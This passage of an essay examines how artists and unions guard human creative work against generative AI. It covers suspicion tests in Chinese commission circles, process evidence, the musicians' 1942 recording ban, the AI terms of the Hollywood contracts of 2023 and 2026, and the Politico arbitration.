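The commission platform VGen sets a much higher standard of proof than a majority vote. VGen's *How to tell if an image is created with Generative AI* says the platform acts only when it is "100% certain", because it considers destroying an honest artist's livelihood worse than missing an AI user. Complete certainty is hardly ever possible, but VGen is right to weigh the two errors differently. If punishing an innocent artist is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a platform should act only when it is more than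 90 per cent sure. A vote of 78 per cent wouldn't meet that standard even if it meant a 78 per cent chance of guilt, which it doesn't.

### Deterrence without a better court

Most interviewees still thought the tests worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent. One intermediary called the duidu "a filter" that couldn't settle a case once and for all. In the coordination model of the songwriters' circle, a penalty like this helps a human-only norm survive.

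The deterrent may be weak for any one artist, though. Forty tests in three months is about 160 a year. If 10,000 artists were secretly using AI (an invented figure), each would have at most a 1.6 per cent chance of facing a test each year. If losing cost 50,000 yuan, the expected penalty would be 800 yuan a year, which a few extra commissions would cover. Watching a stranger's public disgrace may frighten people more than an expected loss of that size. But the interviews show only that participants believe the tests deter AI use, and nobody has measured whether it has fallen.

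The tests may also deter artists from experimenting. Shen and colleagues warn that artists may stick to one recognisable style because a sudden change attracts suspicion. The Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi had already been falsely accused of using AI after posting pictures in an unfamiliar style, as Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) reports.

Members accept these burdens partly because they trust nobody else to decide. People and detectors both make too many mistakes with finished pictures, and interviewees said platforms look only at the finished picture and a few images of the work in progress. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required platforms to detect and flag suspected AI content, but the flag on Shuixing's picture started a dispute. Going to a notary is expensive. When one accuser looked up the price and told the artist,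 the artist withdrew.

### Files, recordings and logs

An artist can also keep evidence while she works. This has an important advantage over a duidu, because the evidence concerns the disputed picture itself. The main options compare roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Cost to the artist | Loss of privacy | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered work files | Very low | Some: technique and discarded ideas | Fairly easy, by painting over a generated picture in layers |
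| Time-lapse recording | Low if the software makes it | Some: every visible step | Increasingly easy, because AI can generate one |
| Provenance log | Low once software supports it | High: every edit and its time | Hard to alter if the software signs each entry |
| Livestreamed test | High | Very high: hands, desk and a live audience | Hard to prepare, but open to stand-ins and hidden references |

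In 2023 Araizumi answered the accusation with videos and screenshots of layered files. The same evidence would be less convincing today. 凤凰网 shows an AI-generated video of a picture taking shape inside a drawing program, including the rough sketch and colour selection. Members of the Chinese community used to accept process videos and layer files, but lost confidence in them as they became easier to fake. One artist's accusers even took his video as further evidence against him, because it began with clean line work and no draft.

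A provenance log would record who or what made each change, and when. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026), a research review, still lists such records as a direction for future work. They would be most useful for AI-assisted pictures, because a log could show that an artist generated the background and drew the figure. The commissioner could then decide whether that was acceptable, without a vote on what counts as AI. But a log can't show what the artist was looking at, so it wouldn't reveal that she had copied a generated picture from her phone by hand.

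Interviewees suggested improving the duidu by having an e-commerce site hold the money, watching the artist in person, or building a platform with certified voters. It would be easier to check an artist's skill before anyone accuses her. She could sketch for ten minutes on a private video call before the client pays, which would expose most people who can't draw. The platform could also store a recording of her work and open it only if the client complained, so she wouldn't have to show her methods to thousands of strangers. Neither measure would catch a skilled artist who copies generated pictures at home.

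## Union contracts on recorded and generated work

A union can protect human work without spotting AI by eye or ear, because it bargains with employers who know how a film or record was made. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) stopped its members from making records until the record companies agreed to pay into a fund for musicians without work. Musicians got the fund but did not regain the jobs they had lost to recordings. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and renewed the resulting contracts in 2026. Those contracts forbid few uses of AI and mostly make the others slower, more visible or more expensive.

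### The recording ban

Cinemas used to employ musicians to accompany silent films. According to the AFM's own history, sound films had eliminated 22,000 theatre jobs by 1930 and created only a few hundred for musicians who played on soundtracks. The union appealed to the public with newspaper advertisements in which a robot played "canned music", but audiences preferred sound films. During the 1930s jukeboxes and radio stations replaced more live bands with records. In *Stage to Studio* (1996), the historian James Kraft describes how work that had existed in towns all over the country moved to a few studios in the largest cities.

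The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) could not strike against bar owners with jukeboxes, who employed no musicians, but it could strike against record companies. James Petrillo, the AFM's president, forbade members to record for them from 1 August 1942. Members could still play at dances, on the radio and for films, so most of them kept their usual income. Anyone who broke the ban risked expulsion, and an expelled professional would have lost much of his other work.

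The record companies held out for more than a year. They had recorded as much as they could before the deadline, and they reissued old records. Singers generally didn't belong to the AFM, so Frank Sinatra and others recorded with choirs instead of bands. A wartime shortage of shellac, which records were made of, would have limited new pressings anyway. Decca gave in first, in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor settled only in November 1944, after the union had defied an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt.

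The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every new record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on more expensive ones. The money went into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts.

### What became of the fund

The royalty was far too small to replace the lost jobs. If the companies sold 300 million records a year and paid an average of half a cent on each, the fund would receive $1.5 million, or about $68 for each of the 22,000 theatre jobs. That was little more than a week's wages in the late 1940s.

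In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which prohibited employers from paying into a fund that a union alone controlled. The AFM called a second recording ban in January 1948, and that December the companies agreed to pay a new fund under an independent trustee. The Music Performance Trust Fund, as it became known, still pays for free concerts.

The fund also divided the musicians. In the 1950s, studio players in Los Angeles complained that the AFM was diverting money from their work to members who had never recorded, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union. The AFM later arranged for part of the record companies' payments to go to the musicians who had played on the records.

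The theatre jobs never came back. Wartime prosperity had brought plenty of dance work, but many famous big bands broke up soon after the war. Records were only one possible cause. Congress had sharply raised the tax on venues with dancing in 1944, and the public had developed a taste for solo singers. The ban may have helped those singers by keeping new band records out of the shops. The strike gave musicians a share of the money from a growing technology, but it couldn't make audiences want live bands the way contra dancers later did.

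### The 2023 contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reached a deal with the Hollywood studios in September 2023 after 148 days on strike, DLA Piper (2023) reported. According to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, its strike order of 13 July stayed in force until 9 November.

The writers' contract lets a studio generate a script but removes the main saving. As the WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains, AI can't count as a writer, and a person given a generated screenplay to work on counts as its first writer. Suppose a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000 (invented fees). If that person counted as a rewriter, the studio would save $60,000 by generating the draft. Under the contract, it pays $100,000 whether or not it generates the draft, and the generated draft can't reduce the writer's credit. The rule covers only material that nobody has published or exploited, so a fully generated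 novel already on sale might fall outside it.

A company must tell a writer when anything it gives them, including notes on a draft, is AI-generated, according to the WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*. The company can't force a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's approval. Producers may still give writers AI-written material to work from, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

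The actors' contract separates digital replicas, which imitate a particular actor, from synthetic performers, which look human but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. In 2023 the studios agreed to get an actor's consent for a replica, with exceptions for some changes to scenes the actor had already performed. Nobody can give consent for a synthetic performer, so the studios agreed to notify the union and bargain with it before using one.

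Consent protects the person copied, but not other actors who might have had the part. When the company behind the video game *Fortnite* used AI for Darth Vader's voice, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. The union still filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, because the company had replaced human performers without notice or bargaining. Some union members had earned money by imitating Vader in games.

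### The 2026 contracts

Both contracts ran out in 2026, and this time neither union went on strike. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that writers approved their new contract on 24 April. Actors followed on 4 June, with 91.42 per cent of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Only about 19 per cent of eligible actors returned ballots, so roughly one in six eligible actors voted for the deal.

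The writers mostly kept what they had, as the WGA explains in its summary of the contract. The actors gained more. Their main AI terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). "Residuals" in this table are the payments performers receive when a production is shown again:

| Subject | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
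| Generated scripts | AI is not a writer; company must disclose | Unchanged |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train AI | No specific notice rule | Notice to the union and a meeting on request |
| Replica the producer did not create | Consent; fee open to negotiation | Consent; at least the daily minimum, plus any residuals due |
| Replica that dubs an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
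| Replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", a strict timetable and possible extra damages |

The strike rule addresses a weakness in the musicians' 1942 recording ban, which record companies got through partly by releasing old recordings. Without the rule, a studio with replicas of its actors could go further and make new scenes without them. But the rule covers only replicas, so it would not stop a studio from trying synthetic performers during a strike.

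The rule on training data is much weaker. The WGA contract requires notice only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for scripts to train a commercial model that is open to the public, so a studio that trains its own private model doesn't have to give notice. Even when the rule applies, the studio only has to discuss "remuneration, if any", and can refuse to pay writers. Advertisers had already accepted a stricter rule in 2025. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), their contract with the union requires its consent before they train a generator on members' work.

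The new contracts run until 2030. The studios asked for four years instead of the usual three, and the unions agreed in return for other gains. Four years is a long time to keep the same rules for AI. Four years before the actors voted, NovelAI had not yet launched the generator that filled Pixiv with AI pictures. The actors' union is still adding contracts in other fields. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reports that a television animation deal with expanded AI protections went to the union's members in October.

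### A price for synthetic actors

Under the 2025 advertising contract, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human actor on camera must pay the union's benefit funds 1.5 session fees, plus any standard fees for showing the advert. A session fee is an actor's basic pay for a recording or filming session.

If the session fee is $1,000 and the fees for showing the advert come to $4,000, a human actor on minimum rates costs $5,000 and a synthetic one $5,500, before pension and health contributions. The synthetic actor could still be cheaper overall, because it needs no travel, wardrobe or make-up, and a well-known human actor charges far more than the minimum. If the advert has no human actor on camera, the contract sets no price, and the two sides have to negotiate one.

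The contract also bars advertisers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money. An advertiser that does so must pay the benefit plans what a human actor would have earned, which is $5,000 in the example. Unless this is added to the ordinary $5,500, the advertiser would pay less by breaking the rule than by following it.

The actors' union was expected to propose a similar payment for films and television, known as the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not accept it, arguing that their use of such performers was still hypothetical. They agreed instead not to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". The contract doesn't define this phrase, but the producer has to show that the synthetic performer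 adds value compared with both a human actor and a replica of a real one. A studio therefore can't justify using one merely by saying that a stunt is too dangerous, since a replica would be just as safe.

If the union thinks a studio has broken these promises, it can seek damages that need not stop at what an actor would have earned. This matters a great deal. Suppose an actor costs $50,000 and a synthetic $5,000, so the studio saves $45,000. If damages couldn't exceed the actor's pay, the studio would come out ahead on average unless the union had more than a 90 per cent chance of winning:

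45,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.9

If damages are $200,000, a 22.5 per cent chance of having to pay them is enough to cancel the saving. The union also expects each case to take about a month, and that delay could cost a production more than the actor would. But an arbitrator may read "significant additional value" generously, and nobody will know how much protection actors have until one has ruled.

### Why a contract is easier to enforce than a custom

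A union can enforce rules more easily than a songwriters' circle, which has to guess what its members do at home. The union deals with a company that has signed a contract, keeps records and wants to hire the same people again. Under the 2026 actors' contract, a company that sells an actor's replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules.

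Notice requirements make secret use riskier for studios. Unlike a musician on Bandcamp or an artist in the Chinese commission circles, a studio that must announce its use of a synthetic performer breaches its contract by keeping quiet, and editors, crew members and other actors may know what it did. Contracts are much less useful against a union member who cheats. If a screenwriter secretly has ChatGPT write her dialogue, the union has no better way to prove it than Bandcamp has to prove that a musician used AI.

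Disputes go to arbitration, in which a private judge makes a binding decision. The writers' contract lists the people who may hear cases in Los Angeles and New York. Unions normally give up the right to strike over most issues while a contract is in force, so arbitration is their main means of enforcement until 2030. After writers ratified their contract, Tom Fontana, president of the WGA's eastern branch, called enforcing it the guilds' "core work", according to the WGA. Unions can threaten to strike again when the contract expires, which gives studios a reason to stay on good terms with the workers they will need.

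### The dispute at Politico

One dispute over an AI clause, at the news company Politico, has already ended. Its journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

Politico then used AI to publish live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also offered paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports of about 500 words. The union filed grievances in August 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found a breach in both cases, because the company had not given notice, bargained or had humans edit the material before publishing it. Some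 of the summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected.

The ruling came on 26 November 2025, about 15 months after the first grievances. In the negotiations that followed, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This was a clear win, but it came long after readers had lost interest in live coverage of a 2024 debate.

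The arbitrator also said that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival" the accuracy and reliability of human work. That argument will weaken as AI improves, but the requirement to give notice and bargain applies however good the tool is. The requirement doesn't prevent Politico from introducing another tool with 60 days' notice, good-faith bargaining and proper editing, and it doesn't guarantee jobs. The union said it represented over 270 journalists when it announced the ruling and over 225 when it announced the shutdown. It didn't explain the difference, which may have nothing to do with AI.

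### Work outside the contracts

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Much of the newer work is in micro-dramas, very short serials that people watch on their phones, and some of their producers have signed only recently. SAG-AFTRA's *The Long and Short of Verticals* (2026) reports that the studio Knockout Shorts signed in February. If a major studio starts making micro-dramas in earnest, the 2026 actors' contract only lets the union ask for talks on terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish advice for actors who negotiate alone.

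Studios can also film abroad, a problem that SAG-AFTRA's contracts can't solve. At a union convention in June, SAG-AFTRA (2026) proposed a resolution supporting federal tax incentives to bring film and television production back to the United States, and the delegates passed it unanimously.

Union contracts are even less able to reach people who generate their own entertainment. Someone who has AI make a cartoon for her children hires no performers, just like the bar owner with a jukebox. Petrillo dealt with the bar owner by striking against the record companies, which needed his members to make new records. A company that sells a video generator doesn't need actors in the same way once it has trained its model. Withholding new performances might slow the next model, but the current one would keep working. A royalty on generated films would therefore probably have to come from copyright law,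 a licensing deal or a tax rather than a strike.

### Members and newcomers

Critics of such rules say that they protect people who already have jobs but harm beginners and buyers. Under a contract at ABC News, for example, the company promises not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, according to CJR. Suppose a newsroom of 100 loses 8 per cent of its staff each year to retirement and other jobs, and AI does the work of everyone who leaves. After five years, about 66 people remain. The company has laid off nobody, but there are 34 fewer jobs for people it would otherwise have hired.

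The writers' new health plan also favours established members. From July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify, 10 per cent more than under the old formula. Experienced writers can stay covered by using points saved from better years, but beginners have none. The Writers Guild replies that the plan was running out of money, since contributions don't cover the average cost of a writer's care until she earns nearly $190,000 a year. AI didn't cause this change, but the change shows how a union under financial pressure may disadvantage its least established members.

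The recording ban also hurt newcomers, while stars with a large back catalogue could still sell old records. Earl Hines's 1943 band, which included the young Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie, never made a commercial record, so listeners lost its music for good.

The unions can answer that minimum terms protect beginners most. An established screenwriter can turn down a job polishing a generated script, but someone looking for her first credit might accept it for very little. The first-writer rule entitles her to the full minimum fee and the credit. This is a good answer as long as the studio still hires a writer, but the rule doesn't help a beginner who would have been the second or third writer on a production that now has only one.

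Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, argues that unionised journalists also protect the quality of what people read, and the uncorrected errors at Politico support him. The argument is less convincing for films, because viewers who care only about the result may enjoy a synthetic performer just as much. But the 2026 actors' contract allows a synthetic performer that makes a film significantly better. So viewers mainly lose the savings from cheaper production, and only if studios would have passed those savings on through lower prices or more films.

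The objection is strong against promises that cover only current staff, but weaker against minimum fees that apply to everyone hired. Payments to a fund can help either group, depending on how the union spends them. The advertising contract sends payments for synthetic performers to pension and health plans, which do little for an actor who has never had a job and so doesn't qualify. The musicians' fund spent its money on concerts, which could give paid work to players who had none.
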